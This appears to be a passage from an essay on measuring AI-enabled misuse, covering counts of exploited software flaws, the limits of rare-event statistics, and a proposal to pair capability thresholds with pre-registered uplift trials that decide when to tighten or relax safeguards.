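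Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google puts the growth at almost 100%, perhaps because Google compares different periods. Google's total is about a tenth of the number implied by VulnCheck's percentage, so the two organisations must define exploitation very differently. Both counts are rising, but neither count measures the number of victims, and attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

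It is harder still to say how much of the rise AI caused. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed, serious flaws that attackers exploited had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, so some of the increase in 2026 might have happened without the newest models. No single developer is responsible for much of it either. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 of the year's recorded flaws, about 0.5%.

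Crash researchers can test drivers' blood and compare those who had taken a drug with those who had not. A similar comparison is harder for cyberattacks, because investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. A developer can search its own records, but nobody has such records for a model that attackers run on their own computers.

Staged releases could provide a better comparison. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that researchers work with companies that release products in phases, since early and late users may differ only in when they got access. This could work for measuring effects on ordinary productivity. For misuse, countries where a company blocks its models may not be a reliable control group, because in the September cases people in blocked countries got access through resellers.

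### Harms that nobody can count in advance

Researchers can measure harms that happen often by counting them. In the same September report, Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps whose AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Researchers could measure how much money victims of such apps lose and whether a new safeguard reduces those losses.

Direct measurement is harder for engineered epidemics, because a few years without one would not show that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in n years, the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly rate is about 3/n. Three years without an AI-assisted epidemic would therefore be consistent with an average of one a year. Showing that the rate was below 1% a year would take about 300 years without one, but companies replace their models every few months.

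Researchers can't ethically run the most direct experiment, which would be to give real attackers a model and see what they do. Instead, they have to use students or professionals, who have different motives and can't attempt the real task. Researchers may also have to keep the results secret. Of the 16 studies covered in interviews by Paskov and colleagues, three were unlikely ever to be made public because of security or commercial concerns.

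### A threshold followed by a trial

Proposals from METR and from Vaccaro and colleagues could be combined to link capability thresholds with effect studies. Righetti wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, and Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set levels of uplift that would trigger closer oversight. These ideas suggest that a company could add provisional safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a dangerous capability, then use trials to decide whether to tighten or relax them.

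The company would have to choose its rules before seeing the results. Suppose it decided that a doubling of success would be unacceptable and used the 95% interval for the uplift ratio:

| Result of the trial | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 1 | Tighten the safeguards |
| The whole interval is below 2 | Relax the safeguards |
| Any other result | Keep them and collect more evidence |

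If an interval fell entirely between 1 and 2, the company would need another rule, because the model would help people, but by less than the amount the company had decided was unacceptable.

The 2025 laboratory trial is a first test of these rules. Its interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the safeguards would have stayed in place, even though the best estimate was that the models gave no help.

That would be the usual outcome for a trial of this size. The next table shows roughly how often the company would relax its safeguards under the twofold rule and under a looser rule that only requires the interval to be below 5. The calculations use 76 people per group and a success rate of 6.6% without AI.

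| True effect of the model | Interval must be below 2 | Interval must be below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20% | 70% |
| Doubles success | 2.5% | 40% |

Under the stricter rule, a company would rarely relax safeguards on a model that doubled people's chances, but it would also keep them on four out of five harmless models. The looser rule would let it relax safeguards on most harmless models, but also on many harmful ones. With 320 people per group, the stricter rule would clear about 64% of harmless models without increasing the share of dangerous models cleared. A larger trial therefore mainly benefits customers whose work the safeguards interrupt, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

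The scheme resembles using police observation together with blood tests to judge drivers, but it reverses the burden of proof. Requiring both kinds of evidence before convicting a driver protects innocent people. Under this scheme, a worrying capability score would be enough to add safeguards, and a company would need evidence about the model's effects before removing them. This makes sense as long as a provisional safeguard harms users much less than a conviction harms a driver. It would be harder to defend if the safeguard kept medical researchers from using a model for a year.

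A more serious weakness is that, with two trials a year, a result would often arrive after the company had replaced the model. Customers would gain little from relaxed safeguards on an old model, and applying the old model's result to a stronger successor could be dangerous. A favourable result should therefore expire when a new model does clearly better on the benchmarks, unless researchers have shown that those benchmarks predict uplift.

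A well-documented case of misuse in which a model gave someone serious help would be a good reason to tighten safeguards immediately. Safeguards should not be relaxed just because the company has found no such cases, since it may have missed some and the safeguards may have prevented others. In the September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. But Fable 5 had been public only since June, and people who wanted help with forbidden work may have chosen a model with weaker filters.

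A company might also be tempted to change its rules after an inconvenient result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register, where researchers would record their plans and have outsiders review them before collecting data. Participation would be voluntary in the United States. In a post that Gounder quotes, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University wrote that no US government policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks.

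Righetti limits the proposal for twice-yearly trials to releases that a company can largely reverse. If a trial of a hosted model shows more uplift than expected, the company can strengthen the model's filters, and a few months of extra risk before then may be tolerable. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this, so it would have to delay the release until it had the trial's result.
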